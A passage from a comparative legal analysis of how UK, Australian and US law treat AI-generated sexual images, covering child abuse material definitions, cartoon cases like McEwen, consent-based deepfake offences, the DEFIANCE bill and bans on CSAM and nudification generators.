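The third element depends on the nature of the image, not the owner's reasons for keeping it. If the image belongs to a series that tells a story, and the series as a whole is not pornographic, a court may find that the image is not pornographic either. Prosecutors treat the first two phrases of the fifth element as examples of obscenity in its ordinary dictionary sense, not as alternatives to it. Unlike the *Miller* test, section 62 has no separate test for serious artistic or scientific value. Artistic purpose matters mainly because it can show that an image is not pornographic. Ministers said in 2008 that the proposal was "not about criminalising art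 or pornographic cartoons more generally", according to Scoop's *UK To Make All Obscene Images Of Children Illegal*.

Section 63 excludes films and other video works that have a classification certificate, such as those issued by the British Board of Film Classification. Owning a recording of a classified film is therefore not an offence under the section, whatever scenes it contains. The exclusion does not cover a scene extracted from the film if one must reasonably assume that someone extracted it solely or principally for sexual arousal.

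The accused also has three defences under section 64, and must prove the one he relies on:

- He had a legitimate reason for possessing the image.
- He had not seen it, and neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was a prohibited image.
- Somebody sent it to him without any request, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The maximum sentence is three years, which the Home Office chose to place the offence below possession of real abuse photographs. A prosecution also needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service. This check is weaker than it may appear, because any Crown Prosecutor can give that consent, and in *Walker* (2016) the Court of Appeal held that notifying the police of a decision to charge is enough.

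Parliament has since reused both definitions in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which creates an offence of making or possessing a CSAM generator. The offence covers tools for producing pseudo-photographs or prohibited images. The Scottish version covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, so a generator built solely to produce cartoons would fall outside it.

### Australia's single definition

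Australian federal law uses one definition for photographs, drawings, writing and some objects. The federal parliament has no general power over crime, but it can legislate on telecommunications. The main federal offences therefore involve a "carriage service", which in practice usually means the internet or a telephone network. State laws, such as New South Wales' *Crimes Act*, cover material that never passes through a carriage service.

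Section 473.1 of the federal Criminal Code, published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), defines "child abuse material". Its main sexual category covers depictions of real or apparent sexual poses and activity. The subject can be a real person or "a representation of a person", but must be someone who "is, or appears to be", under 18. The category also covers a subject who is merely present while somebody else poses or acts in this way. Other categories cover:

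- depictions of specified intimate body parts for a sexual purpose;
- depictions of torture, cruelty or physical abuse;
- written or spoken descriptions of a person who "is, or is implied to be" under 18 in similar situations;
- dolls and other objects that resemble a child, if a reasonable person would think it likely that they are intended for simulated sex.

The words "appears to be" mean that prosecutors do not have to prove the age of a real person in a photograph. Together with "a representation of a person", they also allow a conviction when no real person exists.

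Except for dolls, material falls within the definition only if reasonable people would find the way it presents its subject offensive "in all the circumstances". Section 473.4 requires a court to consider the standards of morality, decency and propriety that reasonable adults generally accept; any literary, artistic or educational merit; and the general character of the material, including whether it is medical, legal or scientific. Merit is thus one factor among several, whereas under *Miller* serious value is enough to keep a work from being obscene.

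Under the Code, "depict" includes containing data from which a visual image can be generated. That wording fits an ordinary image file, which a computer turns into a picture. Read literally, it might also cover the weights of an image model. A defendant could argue that a general-purpose model contains no particular picture, and that the Code requires the material itself to depict a child.

Using a carriage service to access, send, publish, advertise or ask for child abuse material carries up to 15 years in prison, as does possessing files obtained that way. Once prosecutors prove that the accused possessed child abuse material in the form of data, the law presumes that they obtained it through a carriage service unless they prove otherwise. Someone who generated an image offline could try to rebut that presumption, but could still face a state charge. Producing or possessing material with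 the intention of using it in one of the online offences also carries up to 15 years, and running or helping to run an electronic service for such offences carries up to 20. Committing these offences on three or more occasions with other people is an aggravated offence with a maximum of 30 years, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 474.24A Criminal Code Act 1995* explains.

The defences protect people who handle the material for a public purpose. Conduct is lawful if it is of "public benefit" and goes no further than that benefit requires. The Code limits public benefit to enforcing the law, checking compliance with it, administering justice, and conducting scientific, medical or educational research that a minister has approved in writing. The person's motives are irrelevant. Other defences cover police and intelligence officers, people who assist Australia's online safety regulator, and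 developers of content filters who follow a registered industry code or standard. None of these defences applies merely because an image is private or the child is imaginary.

| | Pseudo-photograph (England and Wales) | Prohibited image (England, Wales and Northern Ireland) | Child abuse material (Australian federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Looks like a photograph | Any other image | Images, text, sound and some objects |
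| Threshold | Indecent | Pornographic, with listed content, and obscene | Offensive to reasonable persons, except for dolls |
| Burden for defences | Accused must prove them | Accused must prove them | Accused must point to evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove |
| Maximum sentence | 10 years for making or sharing, 5 for possession | 3 years for possession | 15 years for most offences, 20 for running a service |

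### Is a cartoon character a "person"?

Section 62 expressly includes imaginary children. Australian statutes were less explicit, so judges had to decide whether "person" could refer to someone who did not exist. In *Holland v The Queen* (2005), a case about importing child pornography, Western Australia's Court of Appeal held that it could. One judge relied on ordinary usage, in which a character in a play or story is a person. Another held that the law was meant both to protect children from exploitation and "to shield the community from injury".

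The best-known case is *McEwen v Simmons* (2008). Alan McEwen, of Sydney, had sexual cartoons of child characters modelled on those in *The Simpsons*. Prosecutors charged him under New South Wales law with possessing child pornography and under federal law with using his computer to access it, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Bizarre Australian Criminal Cases*. A local court convicted him. The Irish Examiner's *Simpsons-style cartoon is child porn* reports that the court fined him A$3,000 and required a two-year good behaviour bond for each offence.

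McEwen appealed to the New South Wales Supreme Court, where Justice Michael Adams held that the figures were "persons" under both laws and dismissed the appeal. In his view, a figure could still be a person if it departed "from a realistic representation in some respects of a human being". He justified applying the law to cartoons by saying that such material could "fuel demand for material that does involve the abuse of children", as quoted in Chortle's *Simpsons cartoon 'is child porn'* (2008). This resembles the market argument that the US Supreme Court had found implausible six years earlier in *Free Speech Coalition*. The argument is harder to accept for cartoons than for realistic images, since a cartoon is a poor substitute for a photograph and nobody would mistake one for the other. McEwen's sentence suggests that the court regarded the offence as much less serious than one involving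 a real child. Chortle reports that he would have gone to prison if the images had shown real children.

Lawyers sometimes cite two Queensland cases on the same question, but neither settled it. The first, *R v Campbell* (2009), concerned a written story about a fictional child. The trial judge ruled that the child did not have to be real. Campbell appealed against that ruling, but his lawyers later conceded that it was correct. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because prosecutors had never made clear which copy of the story the charge concerned and had not proved that he knowingly possessed any copy.

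Justice Martin Daubney nevertheless said he saw no reason why the definition should exclude fictional characters, and pointed out that the official notes to the 2004 bill said the material did not have to depict a real person. He accepted that, on this reading, *Oliver Twist* or *Lolita* might fall within the definition if a reasonable adult was likely to find the relevant descriptions offensive. Someone charged over a work of literature would have a defence if he proved that he had it for a genuine artistic or educational purpose. The judge's remarks are persuasive but do not bind later courts, because the point was not in dispute.

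The second case, the District Court of Queensland's *R v Williams* (2014), was a pre-trial ruling about manga, a style of Japanese comics and animation. The defence wanted the judge to rule that a picture of a human-like figure could never satisfy the law. Judge Devereaux refused, partly because he had not seen the images. But he thought it "most unlikely" that such a cartoon could satisfy the law in force at the time of the alleged offence, which required a depiction of "someone". In his view, an image depicts someone only if it looks like a flesh-and-blood person. He gave Homer Simpson as an example of a character who fails that test, which is difficult to reconcile with *McEwen*.

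By then Queensland's parliament had changed the definition, which since 2013 has covered "a person, or a representation of a person". Both sides in *Williams* appeared to agree that this would include cartoons. The judge refused to apply the new words to earlier conduct because they would widen a law that carries heavy criminal penalties. The current definition still uses the phrase, according to the Queensland Law Handbook's *Child pornography offences*.

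### What an output rule makes easier

The strongest practical argument for output rules is that a prosecutor does not have to identify a victim. Judge Devereaux accepted this point even though he doubted that the old Queensland law covered cartoons. He said it is "not possible to locate every described and depicted person", so in practice prosecutors can prove only that the image looks like one of a child. A law that required proof of a real child would let some people who possess real abuse images go free because police could not trace the victim.

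Prosecutors in England also do not have to prove whether a realistic image is real or computer-generated, because the same offence covers both. A defendant therefore gains no defence by claiming that a photograph is computer-generated, the defence that worried Justices Thomas and O'Connor in 2002. The Crown Prosecution Service also warns that technology can make real photographs look AI-generated. If the law exempted virtual images, offenders would have a reason to disguise records of real abuse in this way.

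These rules have also needed little updating because they describe the resulting image rather than the technology used to make it. The 1994 definition covers an image made "by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", which is broad enough to include photorealistic AI images. The UK therefore needed new legislation in 2026 for the generators but not for their output.

A possession ban also lets police take the images out of circulation. The 2009 Act gives them the search, seizure and forfeiture powers that already applied to photographs. This addresses the complaint about confiscation in the 2007 consultation. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government also says that more AI-generated material could affect efforts to identify real victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes such material, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images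 and videos in 2024 and 2025.

The arguments about identification and proof are strong for images that look like photographs, but they do little to justify banning cartoons. Anyone can tell that a cartoon is not a photograph, and investigators will not search for a real child in it. The risk that people would disguise photographs as drawings was a better reason for section 62. Parliament had partly dealt with that risk in 2008 by covering images derived from photographs, but section 62 still helps when police cannot prove where an image came from.

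A ban on purely invented images therefore has to rest on what they might lead people to do, or on a community's wish not to tolerate them. Arguments based on real abuse images do not transfer easily. Griffith and Simon's *Child Pornography Law* (2008), a briefing for the New South Wales parliament, argues that possession is not a victimless offence, because accessing the material makes a person a party to child sexual abuse. That is true of a recording of abuse, but a wholly virtual image may record none. The wish to "shield the community" does apply to invented images, but the US Supreme Court rejected that purpose in *Stanley*, at least for what people keep at home.

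### Why the constitutions lead to different results

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 brought into UK law, protects freedom of expression as a *qualified right*, meaning one that the state may limit for certain purposes. Any restriction must be clearly set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime, protecting morals or protecting the rights of others. Courts test the *proportionality* of a restriction by asking whether its aim is important enough, whether it is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance.

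This test is easier for a government to meet than the one the US Supreme Court applied in 2002. A rational connection between an image and a risk to children can satisfy one part of the UK test, whereas the US government had to show a strong and direct link between the speech and a crime. Protecting morals is also a legitimate aim in its own right under Article 10. The UK Parliament could therefore pass section 62 after ministers admitted they knew of no specific research, while Congress lost in court because its evidence was too weak. If somebody challenged the offence, the government would still have to satisfy the other parts of the proportionality test.

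UK courts also have less power over legislation than US courts do. A UK judge who cannot interpret an Act of Parliament compatibly with the Convention can issue a declaration of incompatibility, but the Act remains in force unless ministers or Parliament change it. A US court can refuse to apply a statute it finds unconstitutional, as the trial judge did in *Anderegg* by dismissing the possession charge. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal.

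Australia's federal constitution contains no general right to free speech. The High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication, which prevents parliaments from restricting political discussion without adequate justification but gives individuals no personal right to speak. Most sexual images have no connection with politics, so the freedom rarely helps someone accused of possessing them. Queensland, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes that protect expression, but these allow reasonable limits and do not let courts strike laws down. This helps explain why *McEwen* and *Williams* were arguments about the meaning of a word. In the US, the same defendants could have argued that the legislature had no power to punish them.

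Proportionality can also favour a narrower ban. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court considered whether a possession offence was a reasonable limit on the constitutional right to free expression. The court held that "person" included imaginary people, a conclusion that judges in *Holland* and *Campbell* later relied on. But it thought that punishing people for private works of their own imagination intruded deeply on free expression and did little to protect children. It upheld the offence but exempted material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. The UK and Australian federal laws have no such exemption.

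## The case for punishing what users do to a person without consent

Rules on what a model produces work poorly for sexual images of adults, because the same picture may be lawful or abusive depending on whether the person in it agreed. Legislatures have therefore mostly regulated what people do with fake sexual images of adults. Breaking one of these rules can be a crime, grounds for a lawsuit, or both.

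### Sharing

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* replaced an offence that covered only "private sexual material", which roughly meant material showing someone in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect privacy. Federal prosecutors told a Senate committee that many deepfakes fell outside this definition. If someone put a woman's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, for example, she could hardly claim an expectation of privacy in a picture of her face. This evidence appears in *Key Issues*, a chapter of the committee's 2024 report on the bill.

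The new offence depends on consent instead. A person commits it by using a carriage service to transmit sexual material that depicts, or appears to depict, an adult, while knowing that the adult does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. Recklessness includes "not giving any thought" to whether the adult consents. Someone who forwards a fake because everyone else in a group chat is doing so can therefore be guilty without having considered consent at all. The offence covers genuine, altered and entirely generated material.

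The Act has exceptions for law enforcement, court proceedings, and genuine medical or scientific purposes. A broader exception applies if a reasonable person would consider the transmission acceptable, given factors such as the content, the effect on privacy, and the relationship between the two people. The accused has to point to some evidence that an exception applies.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, thought the offence could cover a wide range of harmless conduct and leave too much to the discretion of police and prosecutors. It wanted the prosecution to have to prove that the conduct breached community standards, rather than having the law treat acceptable conduct as an exception. It also argued that recklessness was too low a standard for an offence with a maximum of six or seven years in prison, when comparable state offences carried about three.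 The Australian Human Rights Commission considered the penalties appropriate to the harm.

English law covers sharing in section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since January 2024. According to the barristers' chambers 5KBW, the previous offence required proof that the sender intended to cause distress, which many blamed for low prosecution rates. The basic offence now requires only that the sender shared the image intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. A sender who considers whether the person consents, and honestly but unreasonably decides that they do, may escape conviction in Australia but not in England.

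The criminal part of the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is narrower. It covers anyone who knowingly publishes a "digital forgery" online, meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecution must also prove all of the following:

- The person did not consent to the publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
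- What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years, and threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort carries up to 18 months. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. The Act has no express rule on whether the publisher must know that consent was missing.

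The second condition does not fit forgeries well, since the person in a fake has usually exposed nothing. A defendant might argue that the condition removes protection from adult performers, whose bodies are already on public view.

The harm requirement is the main difference from English law. In *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse* (2021), Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, legal scholars who advised on the English reforms, supported an offence that would not require proof of specific harm to the victim. A prosecutor who has to prove harm may need the victim to describe it in court. In the US, though, the requirement gives the government an answer to a First Amendment challenge, because it ties the crime to an injury to a real person.

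### Making

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* extended the law in England and Wales to private creation when it came into force on 6 February 2026, adding two offences to the Sexual Offences Act. Ministers had first announced the offences for the Crime and Policing Bill but moved them to a bill that was further along, according to *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, in the Solicitors Journal. When users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, press coverage suggested that lawmakers had failed to anticipate the problem. The law firm Mills & Reeve cited these offences, among other laws, in response.

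The first, section 66E, makes it a crime to intentionally create a purported intimate image of another adult without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consented. The image must look like a photograph or film. The prosecution does not have to prove a sexual motive, harm or a plan to show the image to someone else. Editing a genuine photograph counts as creating an image only if the result shows something intimate that the original did not, or adds another person, so merely brightening or cropping a real intimate picture does not count.

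A defendant who proves they had a "reasonable excuse" for creating the image is not guilty. The Act does not define the phrase, and the government must review how the defence is working and publish its findings by early February 2028. Only magistrates can try the offence, and the maximum sentence is six months, which would rise to 51 weeks if an older sentencing provision came into force. Prosecutors have up to three years to bring a case, provided they do so within six months of having enough evidence, which helps when a victim discovers an image late.

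Keeping a fake image of an adult is not a separate offence in England. Parliament instead treated the image, and anything containing it, as something used to commit the crime of creating it, so a court can take away the offender's phone or laptop. This achieves part of what a possession ban does for images of children, but only after a conviction.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a related offence of taking a real intimate photograph without consent, which had not come into force by July 2026. The basic offence also has a maximum sentence of six months, but this rises to two years for someone who acts for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. Section 66E has no such aggravated version, so someone who fakes a picture to humiliate a person would face a shorter maximum sentence for making it than someone who secretly takes a real one for the same reason.

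Australian federal law punishes making a fake only if the maker also transmits it. The maximum sentence is then seven years, rather than the six for transmission alone. The Attorney-General's Department justified the increase by saying that creating or altering the material is more serious than passing on someone else's. That reasoning would also support an offence of creation alone. The federal parliament's limited power over crime probably helps explain why there is no such federal offence. Senator Paul Scarr, in his *Additional Comments* on the bill, wrote that constitutional issues required both federal and state action. In its *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*, the Attorney-General's Department accepted a recommendation to keep working with the states on harmonised creation offences.

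In 2025, the New South Wales parliament renamed a division of the state's Crimes Act from "Recording and distributing intimate images" to "Producing and distributing intimate material", as Mondaq's *The offence of producing or distributing deepfake porn without consent in NSW* explains. It is now a crime there to create or share sexually explicit images, video or audio of a person without consent, even if they are entirely AI-generated, according to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Law against image-based abuse*.

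### Requesting

The second English offence, section 66F, punishes someone who intentionally requests a purported intimate image of another adult without that adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The crime is complete when the person makes the request, "regardless of whether the purported intimate image is created".

Suppose a man in Leeds posts a message in an online forum asking for a fake nude of a colleague, and nobody replies. He has already committed the offence, because the section covers requests to people in general as well as to a particular person. If a stranger had offered to make the picture for a fee, paying it would also count as a request. A second forum user who asked for any resulting picture to include a particular detail would commit the offence too. It doesn't matter where the stranger is. The offence is useful when the maker is anonymous or abroad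 and the customer is the only person the English police can reach.

Only consent to the request itself counts. For example, a woman might agree to let her partner ask a particular artist for such an image without agreeing to a public post that names her.

Like *United States v. Williams*, section 66F leaves unclear whether a request typed into a program counts. A request has to be directed or available to a "person". Someone who runs a model on a home computer isn't asking anyone, although section 66E applies if an image results. A request to a hosted service is harder to classify. Prosecutors could argue that it goes to the company, which is a person in law, while a defendant could reply that only software received it. This matters most when the service refuses, because no image then exists for section 66E to cover. The English law of attempts doesn't cover a refused request either, because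 it excludes offences that only magistrates can try.

### Suing instead of prosecuting

The US Senate passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* on 13 January 2026. It would let people depicted in realistic intimate forgeries sue in federal court, under an expanded version of a 2022 law on genuine intimate images. They could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without their consent:

- disclosed the forgery;
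- produced or possessed it with intent to disclose it;
- solicited and received it;
- produced it, even with no intention of disclosing it, if the producer knew or recklessly disregarded that this harmed the person or was reasonably likely to.

A defendant would be liable only if they knew that consent was missing or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A request that produces no image would not be enough. Successful claimants could choose a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, instead of proving their losses. A court could also let the claimant use a pseudonym and order the defendant to delete the image. Claimants would have ten years to sue from when they reasonably discover the violation or turn 18, whichever is later.

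The bill is not yet law. It had stalled in the House of Representatives by 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). Hilton went to the Capitol to lobby for a vote and told reporters that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns. Some states already allow such lawsuits, including Texas, California and Virginia, according to the website Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act* page.

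A civil claim lets a victim act without waiting for a prosecutor, and the standard of proof is lower. It is much less useful against a defendant with no money. The Australian Federal Police Association told the Senate committee that civil proceedings would have no effect on a "low-income, asset-light individual". The victim also has to find out who made the image, which may be impossible, according to the findings in the DEFIANCE bill.

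| | Australia: sharing | TAKE IT DOWN Act: sharing | Section 66E: making | Section 66F: requesting | DEFIANCE bill: civil claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Transmitting by internet or phone | Publishing online | Creating | Requesting, even if no image results | Disclosing, producing, possessing to disclose, or soliciting and receiving |
| Consent needed for | Transmission | Publication | Creation | The request | The act in question |
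| Mental element | Knows consent is missing, or is reckless about it | Publishes knowingly, and either intends harm or causes it | Intends to create, with no reasonable belief in consent | Intends to request, with no reasonable belief in consent | Knows or recklessly disregards that consent is missing; for production alone, likely harm as well |
| Must the image be realistic? | Not stated in the offence, though an official note refers to realistic depictions | Yes, indistinguishable from an authentic image | Yes, must look like a photograph or film | Yes, same definition | Yes, indistinguishable, even if labelled as fake |
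| Defence | Four exceptions, including reasonable acceptability | Listed exceptions, such as police work and medical purposes | Reasonable excuse, which the accused must prove | Reasonable excuse, which the accused must prove | Exceptions based on the 2022 law |
| Maximum penalty or award | 6 years, or 7 if the sender made it | 2 years | 6 months | 6 months | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages; punitive damages also possible |

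The TAKE IT DOWN column covers images of adults. For forged images of minors, the Act requires a different intent and sets a maximum sentence of three years in prison. It leaves images that count as child pornography to the harsher statutes.

### Why make consent the test?

Supporters of conduct rules can point to a specific victim, the person shown in a sexual image that someone made or shared without their consent. Nobody has to prove that the image will encourage a later crime, which was the argument that failed in *Free Speech Coalition*.

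The evidence of injury is also direct. Professor Rebecca Delfino told the Australian committee that victims had suffered panic attacks and been afraid to leave their homes, and that some compared the experience to earlier sexual assaults. Other witnesses described damage to careers and friendships, and women withdrawing from public life online. This evidence mostly concerns images that other people had seen, so it supports offences for sharing images better than offences for creating them privately.

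The wrong lies in acting without consent, so an offence based on consent works the same way whether the image comes from a camera, a photo editor or a generative model. The Australian Federal Police favoured the 2024 bill's wording because, they said, technology-neutral offences would not go out of date. The old offence had done so. Its drafters assumed that a sexual picture of someone must come from a private moment in that person's life, and face-swapping made that assumption false.

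Technology-neutral wording is less precise, however. Professor Jonathon Clough told the committee that the bill should state more clearly that a fake has to be realistic. Without that limit, a crude cartoon of a politician might count as material that "appears to depict" a real person, and its publisher would have to rely on the exception for acceptable conduct. The US and English definitions avoid this problem by requiring an image that could pass for a photograph or an authentic picture.

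Conduct rules also leave lawful uses of a model alone. An adult can generate an intimate image of themselves, and a film studio can create a nude scene digitally with an actor's agreement. If someone uses the same software to make an abusive image, only that person is liable. A ban on the software would affect all its users, and its developer would have to guess what they might do.

However, a consent test cannot justify punishing someone for a wholly virtual image, because the image depicts no real person who could give or refuse consent.

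### Private images that nobody shares

Creation offences raise a harder problem. If someone makes a fake image of a colleague and never shows it to anyone, the colleague may never learn that it exists. People disagree about whether she has suffered a wrong that the criminal law should punish.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, advised against making it an offence to create an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). According to *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022), the Commission accepted that making such an image violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but thought the harm was not serious enough for the criminal law until somebody shared the image. Parliament made it an offence in 2025.

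The Commission's position has support in free speech law. *Stanley* and *Sharpe* both protected some material that people keep to themselves, although neither case involved a fake of a real adult. Few people would want the police involved when someone fantasises about a colleague, writes the fantasy in a diary or sketches it, and on this view a generated image is a more vivid version of the same thing. The law can still punish a maker who later shares the image or threatens to, which are the acts that most clearly change the victim's life.

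Supporters of a creation offence deny that the image is only a thought. The Australian Federal Police called creation itself "a form of abuse". Allen argues that a typical face-swap wrongs both the woman whose face the maker uses and the adult performer whose face the maker erases. In The Nightly's *Survivors and advocates plea for Labor's deepfake pornography laws to go further*, Rachel Burgin, who runs an Australian organisation that campaigns against sexual assault, called for an explicit creation offence. Professor Asher Flynn told the Senate committee that some perpetrators try to control a partner or demand sex by threatening to create an image. A ban on threatening to share images may not cover this.

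Voyeurism is the closest comparison. English law punishes someone who secretly films another person in a private act, even if the victim never finds out and nobody else sees the film. So the law already punishes some sexual wrongs that cause no distress. But a voyeur intrudes on a real event and learns what the victim's body looks like, while the maker of a fake learns nothing true about the victim and usually starts from a picture that was already public.

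A stronger reason for the offence is that other people can get hold of a file, unlike a thought. A flatmate may find it, a hacker may steal it, or the maker may send it to friends after an argument. If the image came from a hosted service, there may also be a copy on a company's servers. US judges have disagreed on a similar point in the cases on morphed images of children.

The wording of section 66E fits this argument about exposure better than the argument about autonomy. It covers photorealistic fakes, which other people might believe if they got out, but not explicit pencil portraits. If the wrong lay entirely in making a sexual image of someone without consent, the two would be equally bad. Yet the section also covers somebody who generates a fake on a home computer and deletes it a minute later, when the risk of exposure is very small. That person's only protection is to persuade a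 court that they had a reasonable excuse. Under the DEFIANCE bill, the person depicted would have to show that the maker knew of the harm or recklessly disregarded a reasonable likelihood of harm.

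## The case for banning tools made to produce forbidden images

A capability rule can apply to a program before anyone has used it to make an image, while a creation offence applies only afterwards. The UK Parliament, an Australian legislator and lawmakers in at least two US states have drafted capability rules since 2025. They all had to define the banned tool narrowly enough to exclude the ordinary software that offenders build on, and they chose different tests to do this.

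### Section 72: generators of CSAM

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. The offence covers making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating CSAM or facilitating its creation, as well as possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in that way. A "thing" can be "information in electronic form", which is wide enough to cover a file of model weights. The thing does not have to produce an image by itself, because facilitating is enough.

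The test is what the tool is for, so the ability to produce an illegal image is not enough to make a tool illegal. Prosecutors could try to prove its purpose from the training data, the file's name or how its maker advertised it. Section 72 does not specify whether the purpose is the one the maker actually had or the one an observer would infer from the design. Section 99, the parallel offence for fake images of adults, expressly adopts an observer's view. A defendant could argue that Parliament would have used the same words in section 72 if it had wanted the same test.

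A possession charge depends on the purpose of whoever made or adapted the tool, so the person who has it need not have used it or planned to. A man who downloads an ordinary image model intending to make CSAM with it does not commit this offence by having it, because nobody made or adapted the model for that use. He commits an older offence once he generates CSAM.

English law already had offences for criminals' tools, but the closest of them asks more of the prosecution. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person who has an article for use in fraud is guilty only if they intend somebody to use it that way. Section 72 contains no such requirement. It relies on defences to protect people who have a generator innocently, and the accused must prove them:

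- Somebody sent the generator without any request, and the accused did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- The accused did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a CSAM generator. This applies to possessing, supplying and offering, but not to making or adapting.
- The accused acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
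- The accused worked for an intelligence agency, or worked for or assisted Ofcom, and acted for the purposes of its functions.

The tool offence has no general defence of legitimate reason, though the 2009 Act provides one for possessing a prohibited drawing of a child. An academic who studies these tools therefore has less protection than one who studies the drawings, and would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence or on the permission that the law lets ministers grant for testing.

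The offence carries a maximum of five years in prison, the same as possessing an indecent photograph of a child. Offenders sentenced to 12 months or more are also subject to the notification rules commonly called the sex offenders register. British citizens and companies can be prosecuted in England for making or supplying a generator abroad.

None of this applied when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in spring 2026. Its commencement section requires a Secretary of State to set the starting date of section 72 by regulations, with no deadline. The official text still showed section 72 as not in force on 25 August 2026. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice and the Scottish Ministers decide when the matching offences start in their parts of the UK, so the same file could become illegal on different dates in different parts of the country.

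Two related offences in Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* were also yet to take effect in August. One extends a 2015 ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to guidance on creating CSAM. The old definition left out pseudo-photographs, so it did not cover most guides to making AI images. The other carries up to ten years in prison for running, maintaining or moderating an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child sexual exploitation and abuse. Because prosecutors must prove that intention, the offence does not cover a company whose users misuse its service without its knowledge.

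### Section 99: generators of fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is how the conduct would look to a reasonable person who considered all the circumstances.

This wording makes a disclaimer much less useful. A company might state in its terms that customers may upload only pictures of themselves while advertising the product as a way to undress classmates. The jury can consider both the terms and the advertisement, and it need not accept the company's own account of the product's purpose.

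The test also applies separately to each person who handles the tool. A reseller who markets an ordinary photo editor as a nudification tool may be guilty of supplying it for use as a generator, even though the editor's developer did nothing wrong. Section 72 is narrower here, because its supply offence covers only things that somebody has made or adapted for creating CSAM. A person who recommended and passed on an unmodified general-purpose model for that use would probably fall outside it, though prosecutors might charge them with encouraging or assisting a crime.

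When ministers proposed the ban, Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it would cover all intimate image generators, whether people used them with or without consent. The offence therefore covers an app that lets adults make nude pictures of themselves, but its maker avoids conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone using it to create images of people without their consent.

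The Act does not list those steps, but they could include checking the identity of the person in an uploaded picture or refusing pictures of third parties. A maker who took all the reasonable steps but one would have no defence. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), the EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban also uses safeguards as a test, but for some systems it makes their absence part of the prohibition.

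Police received guidance on the offence three and a half months after it began, when the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) on 15 October. The guidance is non-statutory, so courts will still have to decide what a reasonable person would consider and which steps are reasonable.

### Why one offence punishes possession and the other does not

Under section 72, a person can go to prison for having the tool. Section 99 has no possession offence, so someone who downloads and keeps a nudification app does not breach that section. Hanson and Levitt described this as deliberate. The ban was aimed at the people and companies who design, supply and profit from these tools, "rather than focussing on the individuals using such tools".

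The difference also follows from the law on the images. Only the few people protected by a specific defence can lawfully make CSAM with a generator, and keeping the result is a crime. Making it an offence to possess the tool therefore takes away almost nothing its owner had a right to do. But a realistic nude image of an adult is lawful if that adult agreed to it, and English law has no separate offence of keeping one made without consent, so it would be odd to imprison someone for having the tool when they could lawfully have the picture.

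Section 99 still covers some private users, because it applies to making and adapting as well as supplying. A hobbyist who adapts a model at home to produce fake nudes of adults may commit the offence without showing the model to anyone. If he had downloaded the identical file from somebody else, he would commit no offence until he created an image without consent. Someone who builds the tool is arguably more to blame than someone who downloads it, but the risk to the people they might depict is the same.

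### The Australian bill: "sole or dominant purpose"

In 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's House of Representatives, presented the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025*. It was a private member's bill, meaning the government had not introduced it, and such bills rarely become law.

Her first proposed offence covers anyone who uses a carriage service to download, access, supply or offer to supply a technology, or to enable someone else to access it. The technology's "sole or dominant purpose" must be to create child abuse material. The maximum sentence is 15 years, which is three times that of section 72 and equal to the Australian maximum for accessing or sharing the material itself.

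*Absolute liability* applies to the use of a carriage service. The prosecution would have to prove that the accused used one, but not that they knew it, and an honest mistake about it would be no excuse. The bill does not specify what the accused must know about the technology's purpose, so the Criminal Code's default rule would require recklessness, which means being aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably taking it.

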